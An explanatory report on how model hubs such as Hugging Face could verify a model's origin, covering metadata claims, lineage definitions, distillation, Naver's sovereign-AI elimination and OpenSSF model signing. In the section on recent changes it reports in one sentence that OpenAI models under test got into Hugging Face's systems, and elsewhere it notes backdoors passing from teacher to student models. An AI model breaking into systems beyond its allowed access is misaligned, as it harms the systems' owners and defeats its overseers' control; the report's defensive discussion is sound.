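# Verifying where AI models come from: how model hubs could do it, and whether they should

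## What a model hub is and what it checks today

A model hub is a website where many people and organizations upload AI models, which anyone can usually download. The best known is the Hub run by the company Hugging Face. Hubs exist because training a large model from scratch costs more than most people can afford. A developer who wants a chatbot for a hospital will usually download an existing model, adapt it and often upload the result, which someone else then builds on.

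Uploaded models usually come with statements about who made them, which earlier model they started from, and sometimes which data went into them. People who use or build on a model rely on these statements, because a licence on the earlier model may bind everyone who builds on it, and a flaw in that model may carry over to models derived from it. Most of these statements go unchecked. Whether a hub could or should check them depends first on what it receives and what it already examines.

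When the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, it said the platform had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. The purchase had not closed by early December, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of the platform's public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389.

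NVIDIA runs another hub, the NGC catalogue, and signs the models it publishes there. Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, also hosts models. ModelScope, from Alibaba, is the main Chinese hub. Ollama offers a library of models and a program for running them on a user's own computer. The same model file can be on several of these sites under different names.

### One upload, from start to finish

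A developer at a small firm might download an open language model, train it further on the firm's customer-service conversations, and then want to publish the result on Hugging Face.

The developer first creates a repository, a folder that stores the model's files and their history. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use for code. Git records each change as a "commit" with an author name and a date, and earlier versions stay available. The repository's address combines an account name and a model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. The account can belong to a person or an organisation, and creating an organisation only requires filling in a form.

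The developer then uploads the weights as one or more large files. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts, often billions of them in a language model. The file format affects security. Pickle, long the default of the PyTorch library, is a list of instructions that Python carries out on loading, so a pickle file can run any program its maker put there. Safetensors, the format Hugging Face recommends, holds the numbers and a header that describes them, and its loader rejects a file with bytes that the header doesn't account for. Programs that load GGUF, a format popular for running models at home, read the ranges that the header points to and ignore the rest. Düzgün found that one attacker had used the ignored part to hide a Windows trojan at the end of two model files.

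A configuration file, usually config.json, describes the model's architecture, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The loading software needs this description to build the network that uses the weights. This step can pose a security risk. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, the configuration file determines which components the software starts, and The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) described three flaws, since repaired, that let a crafted repository run its own code during loading. The file is weak evidence of ancestry because unrelated models can share an architecture and anyone can edit the file.

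The last item is the model card, a text file named README.md that the Hub displays as the model's front page. It contains a free-form description, preceded by a block of fields for details such as the licence, language and training datasets. In the base_model field, our developer enters the Hub address of the model they started from, or several addresses if they combined models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the Hub then shows the base model on the page, lets visitors filter by it, and infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, unless the uploader has set that too. The Hub infers only the type of relationship and takes the base model's name from what the uploader typed.

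All of this documentation is optional. *Building a model card*, part of Hugging Face's online course, states that a model can be published without a card.

### How one model comes from another

The developer in the example fine-tuned the base model, which means they continued training its weights on new data. This typically changes the weights only slightly. A variant that takes less compute leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which the developer can publish by itself.

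Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging. If *a* and *b* are the weights at the same position in two models, the merged model's weight there is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, for some *t* between 0 and 1. Simple averaging needs models with the same architecture, and it tends to work well only when they also share an ancestor.

Quantization stores each weight with less precision, say in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory but loses some quality. Pruning deletes weights or entire layers that contribute little to the output.

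With all of these methods, the derived model keeps weights from the base model, altered or reduced in number but in principle recognisable. But in distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and none of the teacher's weights pass to the student. The student's starting weights often come from a third model, so a distilled model can have two parents, one that supplied its starting weights and another whose outputs it was trained on. Hugging Face's four relationship types include neither distillation nor pruning.

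Uploaders often put a model's whole lineage in the repository's name instead, but they can type any name, whatever the weights are. One 2026 repository was named Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF. At face value, that describes one of Alibaba's Qwen models, trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude and converted to GGUF. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists it among six repositories with a script that installed data-stealing malware.

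### Hashes and signatures

Two ideas from cryptography underlie most of what a hub can check mechanically.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so people can check whether two copies of a file are identical by comparing their hashes.

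Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories that Düzgün had found. Cornelißen then checked a model on Ollama without downloading the model itself, fetching only its manifest (a short listing that includes the hashes of the model's files). The SHA-256 hash exactly matched that of one of the five malicious files. The model was still available on Ollama and had been downloaded 173 times.

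A matching hash is about as strong as evidence gets that two files are identical. But one round of fine-tuning, or a conversion from 16 bits to 4, produces a file whose hash has nothing in common with the original's, so hashes can identify copies of a model but not models derived from it.

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both that key and the file. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so a valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who the holder is, which requires a separate way to link keys to people, or that the holder made the file, since a thief can also sign a stolen model.

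### What Hugging Face checks or displays

Hugging Face knows which account pushed a file, because pushing requires a login, but it generally doesn't know whether the account belongs to the party its name suggests. In spring 2026 someone created an organisation called Open-OSS and uploaded a copy of the model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal data in text, together with a malicious loader script. The Hacker News reported that the fake reached first place in the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated those figures, which if anything makes the problem worse, because many visitors judge a model by its downloads and likes when they have nothing better to go on.

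The closest thing to an identity check is the badge for verified organisations. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* page, the badge depends on a verified domain name and comes with a setting in the paid Team and Enterprise plans. It is good evidence that the organisation controls a certain web domain, but it isn't evidence about any particular model. A missing badge means little, because many honest publishers don't pay for a plan.

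Commit signing applies to individual changes. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* notes that Git by itself lets anyone put any author name on a commit. To guard against this, a user can generate a key pair, upload the public key to their account and sign commits with the private one. The Hub then marks a signed commit "Verified" if the signature is valid and "Unverified" if it isn't, and shows no label on unsigned commits. A "Verified" label establishes that somebody with a key registered to that account made the commit.

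The badge covers only the upload and doesn't show who wrote the contents. For instance, the user AbdulElahGwaith has a repository called diffusers, the name of Hugging Face's own library. The commit that added files to it through the standard upload tool bears the badge. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a Hugging Face representative confirmed that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so people who tried to check a signature on their own computers could get a different result from the one on the web page.

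Signing is also optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on it. Since June 2026, a feature called Trusted Publishers has let developers publish from an automated build system without storing an access token in that system. This tightens control over who can upload, but it doesn't inspect the model either.

The remaining checks are scans for dangerous content, and there are a good many of them. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists three that the company runs on all repositories:

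- The malware scan compares files with the signatures of known malicious programs, using the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV. A clean result means that nothing matched.
- The pickle scan reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and lists the outside functions that the file would call. Suspicious ones get a highlight. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page calls the method "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.
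- The secrets scan searches for passwords and access keys that the uploader left in the files by accident, and emails the owner when it finds one that works. This protects the uploader more than the person downloading.

The Hub also shows scan results from outside companies. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle and several other formats. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, code inside a weight file is not always malicious, so to reduce false alarms, JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do instead of only listing suspicious calls. Since October 2025 the Hub has also displayed findings from VirusTotal (2025), a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines. The Hub looks these up by hash, so it has no verdict for a file that VirusTotal has never analysed.

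These scans miss some malicious files. The five malicious models that Düzgün found had been downloaded 2,428 times in total and were still online at the time of the scan, even though the site runs every file through a malware scanner. One of them contained a compressed trojan, and compression removes the patterns that antivirus engines recognise. For verifying origin, the more important limitation is that the scanners only check whether a file is dangerous, so a harmless file with a completely false account of its ancestry will pass every scan.

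Recent additions haven't changed this. The newest entries in Hugging Face's *Changelog*, which run to early November 2026, include a redesigned search box, a filter by author and login by passkey, which makes it harder to steal a publisher's account. The company also now sells Nightwatch, a monitoring service for Enterprise customers that came out of a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got into Hugging Face's systems. In a typical alert described by Clubic, an account logs in from Paris and, eight minutes later, makes a private dataset public from an address in Singapore. Nightwatch monitors accounts, and Clubic's description doesn't mention comparing one model with another.

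### What rests on the uploader's word

Almost everything on the model card is the uploader's own claim, including the description, the list of training datasets, and especially the base_model field. Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe any step that compares the uploaded weights with those of the model named in that field. An uploader can name a famous parent to benefit from its reputation, or leave out the real one to present a modest fine-tune as original work. The field may also be blank because the uploader forgot to fill it in.

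*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of some 1.9 million models carried the tag, though some of the others are originals with no parent to name. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that both people who publish models and people who reuse them rank undocumented base models among the most serious obstacles to tracing where a model came from.

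The Hub's own features rely on this field. In May 2026 Hugging Face added a "Base only" switch to its models page that leaves "just the original base models" (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). The switch seems to rely on the uploaders' entries. If so, it lists a derived model with an empty field as an original.

People correct model cards by hand. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, a Hugging Face employee with the username nielsr offered a model's owner a revised card with the missing base_model entry filled in. The page already had the tag "qwen3", which identified the architecture family, but the owner still decided whether to name the parent model on the card.

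## What a claim about a model's origin can mean

Someone who says that a model "comes from Alibaba" might mean that Alibaba uploaded the files, that another developer started from Alibaba's weights, or that another developer trained the model on text that one of Alibaba's models generated. A hub would need different evidence to check each of these claims.

### Four claims

*Publisher identity* is the claim that a particular person or organisation released a particular set of files. The publisher isn't always the account that hosts the files. The card for Empero's *Qwable-9B-Claude-Fable-5* lists Empero as the developer, but the repository is under an account with another name.

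*File integrity* is the claim that a user's files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones the publisher released. This can be true even if the publisher released malicious files.

A model's *weight lineage* is the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend. Model B descends from model A if B's developer used some of A's trained weights in B, changed or unchanged. "Trained from scratch" is also a lineage claim, meaning that the chain is empty and training began from random weights.

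A *training record* is an account of the data, code and computation that produced the model, including any other models whose outputs the developer trained on. This is usually the hardest claim to check, because the weights don't contain a list of what went into them.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a firm downloads a Qwen model from Alibaba, fine-tunes it briefly, announces it as its own work from scratch, and signs the files. The claims about publisher identity and file integrity are true, because the signature is valid and the firm did release those files, but the lineage claim is false. The signature may even make the false claim more convincing, since some users will take a tick next to the firm's name as support for everything on the page.

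A claim about a model's base can also be checked when the uploader's identity is unknown. In June 2026 the pseudonymous uploader lordx64 published *Qwable-v1*, whose metadata has one tag for the base model and another for the training dataset. Anyone can check the base model tag by downloading both models' weights and comparing them, but this would leave the dataset tag unchecked. If a mirror site served a damaged copy of *Qwable-v1*, both tags could still be accurate about the original, even though the copy would fail a file integrity check.

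### Six categories of supply-chain information

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject more finely, into six categories. The paper is joint work by the networking company Cisco and VAIL, a firm that identifies models by their behaviour. The table shows these categories beside the four claims.

| Category | What it covers | Nearest of the four claims |
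|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Publisher identity, but wider |
| Model-weight provenance | The base models, fine-tunes, merges, pruning and formal distillation behind the weights | Weight lineage, plus some distillation |
| Data provenance | Where the training and evaluation data came from and how developers changed it | Training record |
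| Model-mediated training influence | Models that wrote training text, labelled it, criticised answers or supplied rewards | Training record |
| Operational control | Who hosts the running system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | None |
| Behavioural characteristics | Observed similarities in what models do | None, though they can be evidence of lineage |

File integrity isn't on the list, perhaps because the paper compares families of models, not copies of a file. Operational control is the most useful addition. It describes a particular deployment, since the same weights can run on a hospital's own server or in a foreign company's cloud.

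### Cisco's definition of provenance

Chang and colleagues take their definition of provenance from the "Model Provenance Constitution", a document in which Cisco tries to settle when one model counts as derived from another. Reviewers had been giving the same pair of models different labels, each with defensible reasons. The Constitution restricts provenance to the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights, and it links two models if at least one of five conditions holds:

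- direct descent, where training started from the other model's weights;
- indirect descent, through distillation from a teacher;
- mechanical transformation, such as quantization, pruning, merging or a change of format;
- identity, meaning a byte-for-byte copy;
- transitivity, meaning any chain of the above.

The Constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that don't count as derivation. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so the Constitution treats the two as independent. It also treats the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as independent, because neither started from the other's weights.

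These exclusions work well for licences, since a licence on one set of weights shouldn't bind everyone who uses the same network design, but they work less well for security. If someone had poisoned the data behind Llama 2, both sizes could have the same flaw despite being "independent" in Cisco's sense, and a security team would want to check both.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the weights (such as matching hashes or comparing layers), and third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Official documentation is the publisher's own claim. It is good evidence when admitting the link is against the publisher's interests, but much weaker when a famous parent would make the model more attractive.

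In unclear cases the Constitution labels a pair of models independent. Cisco's reason is that a false link can lead to an accusation of licence theft, whereas later reviews can catch a missed link. This is sensible for accusations, but a missed link is the more harmful error for a hospital that wants to know whether its model descends from one with a known backdoor. A hub could avoid choosing between these errors by showing "unknown" where it has no evidence.

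### Is the line around distillation in the right place?

The Constitution counts formal distillation as a provenance link, but Chang and colleagues note that training on synthetic data alone currently doesn't count. The two differ most clearly in how the student model learns.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly, a word). In the classic form of distillation, the developer reads these probabilities from the teacher and trains the student to match them. In the simpler form, the teacher writes text, and the student learns to predict that text as it would any other. Researchers call both of these distillation, but the second also counts as training on synthetic data.

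Mathematically the two are close. Let *T*(*y*) be the probability that the teacher writes a text *y*, and *S*(*y*) the probability that the student gives it. Training on the teacher's text minimises the average of −log *S*(*y*) over texts that the teacher writes, and

average of −log *S*(*y*) = *H*(*T*) + KL(*T* ‖ *S*).

*H*(*T*) depends only on the teacher, so training the student can't change it. KL(*T* ‖ *S*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match exactly. Training on enough of the teacher's text therefore moves the student toward the same probabilities as training it to match the teacher's probabilities directly. The text is a noisier signal, though, and if the developer filters it, the student learns slightly different probabilities.

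One hard case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025, it had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them, and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the result (TheSequence, 2026). It did not use reinforcement learning or train these models to match R1's probabilities. DeepSeek and nearly everyone else call them distilled models. Their link to Qwen or Llama is clear under the Constitution because training started from those weights. Their link to R1 depends on whether a reviewer goes by the name or the method, which is the kind of disagreement the Constitution was meant to end.

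There is a decent practical argument for drawing the line where Cisco does. The web is full of text written by AI models, and developers who scrape it may not know which models wrote what. If all such exposure counted, most recent models would be linked to a few popular chatbots, and users would learn very little from the label. But this is a reason to separate deliberate use of a teacher from accidental exposure, not a reason to count a teacher's probabilities while excluding 800,000 solutions that a developer had the teacher write.

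The line therefore seems badly placed. A definition based on the descent of weights would be more consistent if it excluded all distillation, since the student needn't receive any of the teacher's weights. The training record would then list both kinds of teacher, as in the four claims above. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which specially built backdoors passed from teacher to student, so anyone tracing a flaw would still have to check that record as well as the lineage. Cisco lists synthetic data among the open questions on which it expects to revise the document.

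### A joke with a believable base model

In summer 2026, many uploaders advertised small Qwen models trained on "traces", or recorded outputs, of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Some were fairly careful about licensing. For example, the page for *Parable Qwen3 4B fable* lists separate licences for the Qwen weights and for two sets of traces, and warns that the terms of the companies behind the original assistants may also apply.

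In early July, AliesTaha uploaded *fable-traces*, whose name suggested another model distilled from Fable. The card described a compact model built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and "tuned for short, conversational replies". According to a spam report on AliesTaha's page, the model answered every question by saying that Egypt had beaten Australia. The card now ends with a disclaimer that the model is a joke. One commenter pointed out that the uploader had added the disclaimer later, and another replied that the accompanying post on X had made the joke clear.

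Not everyone understood this. Early threads on AliesTaha's discussion page had titles such as "Is it legit?" and "will you opensource the dataset?", and the page showed 5,345 downloads in a month. Another account published a converted copy that kept AliesTaha's disclaimer. But the hosting service Featherless lists the model without the disclaimer in *AliesTaha/fable-traces* (2026) and recommends it for "chat-based interactions".

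The only false claim in this case was about training, and the uploader made it mainly through the model's name. No one disputed the publisher's identity or the files' integrity, and there is no sign that the stated base model was wrong. A hub that compared the weights with Qwen's would probably have confirmed the lineage and given the model a reassuring mark, even though the model could talk about only one football match.

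It would also be hard to write a rule that flags the joke but not the serious uploads. The site for *QwenFable* advertises a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 105 trillion tokens generated with Claude Mythos and Fable 5. Even at one dollar per million tokens, that much text would cost $105 million. The site reads like an ordinary product page, but its claim is harder to believe than anything on AliesTaha's card.

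### Merged models and NVIDIA's Nemotron

A merged model has several parents, and the Constitution links it to all of them. In Chang and colleagues' account, a derivation either occurred or it didn't, so a model that contributes only 1% to a weighted average is still a full parent. This suits licences, which may apply however small a parent's share is, but it is a poor guide to which parents contributed most. Merging also makes the training record harder to complete, because it requires a complete record for every parent.

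NVIDIA's Nemotron family shows that models with the same brand name can have different lineages. Chang and colleagues sorted 46 Nemotron models by their documented base weights and found that NVIDIA had built 27 on Qwen, nine on Meta's Llama and ten on its own weights. Two fingerprinting methods gave results consistent with this sorting. All nine Llama-based models have "Llama" in their names, as Meta's licence for those versions requires, but only one of the 27 Qwen-based models has "Qwen" in its name.

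NVIDIA documents the base models, but a customer who looks only at a model's name would miss them. There can also be more than one earlier model in the chain. NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen on R1's solutions. The weights therefore passed through two Chinese companies before NVIDIA, an American company, published its version. Even the ten models with NVIDIA's own weights may have been trained on Qwen's output, since NVIDIA reports using Qwen models to generate synthetic data and Chang and colleagues' sorting doesn't rule this out.

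### Naver's borrowed encoder

In Korea, the definition of origin decided who stayed in a national contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to compete to build a "sovereign" AI model with government support. On 15 January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the Naver web portal, over its model's origin, although The Korea Herald reported that Naver had scored well on performance and usability. Someone had earlier accused another contestant, Upstage, of a similar problem, then withdrawn the accusation.

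To handle images as well as text, Naver's entry used a vision encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into numbers for the language model to process. According to The Investor, the encoder used pretrained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Naver admitted this but argued that borrowing a proven encoder is normal in the industry, that the encoder was only an "optic nerve", and that it could replace the encoder with its own.

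The project notice, as quoted by Digital Today, called for a domestic model that "carries out everything from model design to pre-training", rather than a fine-tuned foreign one. This is a lineage rule, but it doesn't settle whether a model qualifies when only one part has a foreign parent.

The ministry's explanation then mixed two tests. In a briefing that Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribed, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team must initialise the weights and then train them itself. Under this test, any encoder that starts from Qwen's weights fails, however much the team trains it afterwards. But Ryu also said that outside encoders were common, and that the problem was that Naver had used the weights "as-is", without updating them. Under that test, a team that kept training a borrowed encoder might pass.

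Naver's own report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), contradicts the second account. It says the team left the vision encoder unfrozen throughout training so that the encoder would learn Korean landmarks and script. Seungwon Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (2026) reports an outside analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder weights and Qwen's. Two independently trained encoders would score far lower, and an exact copy would score 100%. So if the figure is right, Naver started from Qwen's weights and changed them a little. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* also gives the ministry's ground as fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with a frozen encoder. The confusion may come from a sister model, described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for which Naver's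 team kept a borrowed audio encoder frozen.

Naver's disclosure was also incomplete. The company told KBS World that it had already disclosed the choice in a technical report. The report on the 32B model says the encoder adopts the "architecture" of Qwen2.5-VL, which a reader could easily take to mean that Naver borrowed the design and trained the weights itself. The difference between reusing weights and reusing only a design matters most for a lineage rule.

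It is also unclear how much of the model was borrowed. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* put the encoder at about 12% of the parameters. But the card for *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, a version with the encoder removed, lists about 600 million parameters for the encoder and roughly 33 billion for the language model, which is closer to 2%. If Naver trained the language model as it describes, the stripped version contains no Qwen weights. KETI-AIR's *HyperCLOVA X KETI-HAECHI-32B*, a multimodal model derived from Naver's, presumably still has them, although its introduction mentions only Naver's model as the parent. Different parts of a model can have different origins, and a single base_model entry can't express that.

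Qwen also influenced the part that nobody disputed. To choose Korean text for training, Naver's team fine-tuned a small Qwen model to score documents for quality, and discarded the low-scoring ones. None of that model's weights ended up in the product. The ministry's briefing dealt only with encoder weights, so its rule covered a 2% component but not the foreign model that helped select training text for the other 98%.

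Whether the decision was right depends on what the contest was for. If the aim was to prove that Korean teams can train every part of a model themselves, Naver failed by starting from Qwen's encoder. The ministry also wanted freedom from outside control, but its case on that point is weaker. Alibaba can't alter or switch off a copy that Naver runs on its own machines, and a change of licence would normally affect later versions, not copies already released. Lee Kyoung-jun, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Herald that the key issue was whether legal or proprietary limits could compromise independent use, rather than open-source use itself. Cho Kyung-hyun of New York University called the decision "regrettable" and said AI's strength lies in combining different inputs into one system.

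Naver has since announced its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). In September, the same ministry chose Naver's consortium to build a national cybersecurity model, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. The ministry promised to score future entries by how much of the training a team had done itself. By August, it was describing independence as a greater priority than in the first round, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

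### Why a model has no single country of origin

Some observers asked whether the ministry would have been as strict about an American encoder. The ministry's stated reasons referred to an existing open model and not to China, so an American one should have failed too, though nobody can tell whether it would have. The question is awkward because the audio encoder's nationality depends on how far back we trace it. SemiAnalysis traces it to Alibaba's Qwen family in China. One step further back, it started from Whisper, a speech model by the American company OpenAI, according to Naver's team.

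The same thing happens on a larger scale. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports on 1,845 models that Korea-based accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. All of them are Korean by publisher, but by base model 49.3% are Chinese, 35.9% American and 14.9% Korean.

Anyone writing a rule about "Chinese models" therefore has to begin with what they are worried about. In a survey that Lee Gyu-lee also describes, 80.2% of 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies mentioned data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. Leaks depend mostly on who hosts the model and receives the data, so a rule against them should look at hosting, remote updates and ownership. A company can run Qwen on its own isolated server without sending its data to Alibaba, but sending data to a foreign host is a problem even if the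 model is Korean.

If the worry is hidden flaws, knowing the publisher's location helps little, and the rule has to cover weights, training data and teacher models. Sanctions and industrial policy differ because a government may care about the publisher's nationality for its own sake. Cisco also points out that a country label can miss a model from an allowed publisher that descends directly from restricted weights. A ban on Chinese publishers would let through all 46 Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues sorted, while a ban on Chinese base weights would stop 27 of them.

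A rule about weights would then have to state how many generations back it reaches, because otherwise the audio encoder would count as coming from two countries. It would also have to state whether a small component counts, and whether any amount of retraining can ever remove the link. Korea's ministry had to work out its answers to these last two questions after the teams had built their models. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* describes software that flags models by geography or manufacturer and sends them for review, but someone has to make these choices before the software can apply them.

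The rule must also state how to treat a model whose origin is undocumented. If such a model counts as domestic, an uploader can pass by leaving the base_model field empty. If it counts as foreign, the rule will also block people who trained a small model from scratch and never filled in the model card.

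## Signatures: who published the files and whether they changed

Publisher identity and file integrity are the easiest of the four claims to check, because programmers have signed software for decades and the same cryptography works for models. But a model is usually a folder of several files, some many gigabytes, and until recently developers had no common way to sign such a folder.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on open-source software security, published a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any type and size.

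### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The signing software goes through four steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. It can also split a very large file into pieces and hash those separately, which is faster because several processors can share the work.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement and signs that. The statement follows in-toto, an existing standard for signed records about software, and has room for other information, such as a model card. An "envelope" keeps the statement and its signature together.
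4. It packages the envelope with whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate (a signed document that links a public key to a name). The result is a small file, by default called model.sig, which the publisher uploads next to the model.

To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each result with the manifest. The model passes only if the signature is valid and every hash matches.

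A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but then an attacker could combine the configuration file from one version with the weights from another, and both signatures would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the whole manifest. Signing the folder as if it were one file would also prevent such mixing. However, publishers often offer the same weights in several file formats, and a user who needed only one would have to download them all to check the signature. With a manifest, users can check only the files they need.

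*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that the signature is in a separate file because putting it inside the weights would mean changing every model format. The paper is from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include people from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft.

### What happens when one byte changes

Imagine a toy model with three files, each containing a single character. These are the real SHA-256 hashes, cut to their first eight digits:

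| File | Content | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 1 | 6b86b273… |
| tokenizer.json | 2 | d4735e3a… |
| weights | 3 | 4e074085… |

Someone who runs a mirror site changes the 3 in the weights file to a 0. A user downloads the model from the mirror and runs the check. The signature on the manifest is still valid, because nobody has changed model.sig. But the weights file now has the hash 5feceb66…, which doesn't match the manifest, so the software rejects the model.

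Red Hat ran a similar test on one of IBM's Granite models. The tester signed the model and verified it successfully, then deleted config.json and ran the verification again. This time the software reported a "Signature mismatch".

The attacker could also put the new hash in the manifest. The hashes would then match, but the publisher's signature would no longer be valid because it covers the old manifest. If the attacker then signed the new manifest with their own key, the hashes would match and the signature would be valid, and only the signer's name would be wrong.

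So the check is only useful if the user's software is set to look for the right signer. The tool that accompanies the format requires the user to specify the signer, and verification has no sensible default, according to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The user has to get the right name or key from somewhere other than the page they are checking.

Deleting model.sig is even easier, and it leaves an unsigned model that looks like most others on a large hub. A signature therefore protects people who refuse unsigned files or at least know that this publisher always signs.

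### Signing with an account instead of a key

Ordinary signing requires the publisher to keep a private key secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign whatever they like. Google (2025) notes that most developers would rather not manage these keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore, an open-source project that OpenSSF oversees, lets developers sign with an account they already have.

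Suppose the developer from the customer-service firm wants to sign a model this way. The signing command opens a login page, where the developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The account provider returns a token, a signed message that confirms who logged in. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the developer's email address.

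The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. After the software signs the manifest, it can delete the private key, so no one can steal the key later.

An automated build job can sign the same way. Its certificate names a workflow, such as a specific file on the main branch of a specific GitHub repository, instead of a person. A company may prefer this because employees leave, and because a workflow identity shows which process made the signature.

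Sigstore records each signature and its time in a public log, so a user can check years later that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's software can add entries to the log but isn't supposed to change or remove them, and outsiders can check whether it has. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. To prove that the log contains a given entry, it supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, so the proof needs about 30 hashes. If the operator altered an old entry, the top hash would no longer be consistent with the copies that other people had saved.

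The log also helps a company find signatures it didn't authorise. An insider with access to the right account or workflow can still sign a model, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in presenting the log as a guarantee that a rogue insider can't release models in the company's name. The log will contain evidence of the signature, but somebody has to look for it. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this automatically. If nobody watches, the log is mainly useful to investigators afterwards.

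### When the publisher signs

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also sees value in signing again at publication, to show that the model went through the publisher's release process.

Neither signature helps if an attacker changes the model before it is first signed. Google says signing lets users trust a model, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 illustrates this condition better than it illustrates a stolen signing key, which is what CoSAI cites it for. The attackers got their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the altered software itself, so a short-lived certificate wouldn't have prevented the attack.

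### Who signs models now

The clearest case is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication, and the model's page shows a "Signed" badge. Users can download the signature and check it with the open-source tool.

Signing models was easier for NVIDIA than it would be for Hugging Face, because NVIDIA both runs the site and publishes the models it signs. It has one identity to manage, and users know whose signature to expect.

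The NGC arrangement still has a weak point, because NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from NGC as well. An intruder who controlled the site could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. Someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

The badge is also easy to misread. NVIDIA's own example is the page for its signed copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. A successful check shows that the user has the files NVIDIA released, but not whether NVIDIA or anyone else had altered Meta's files before then.

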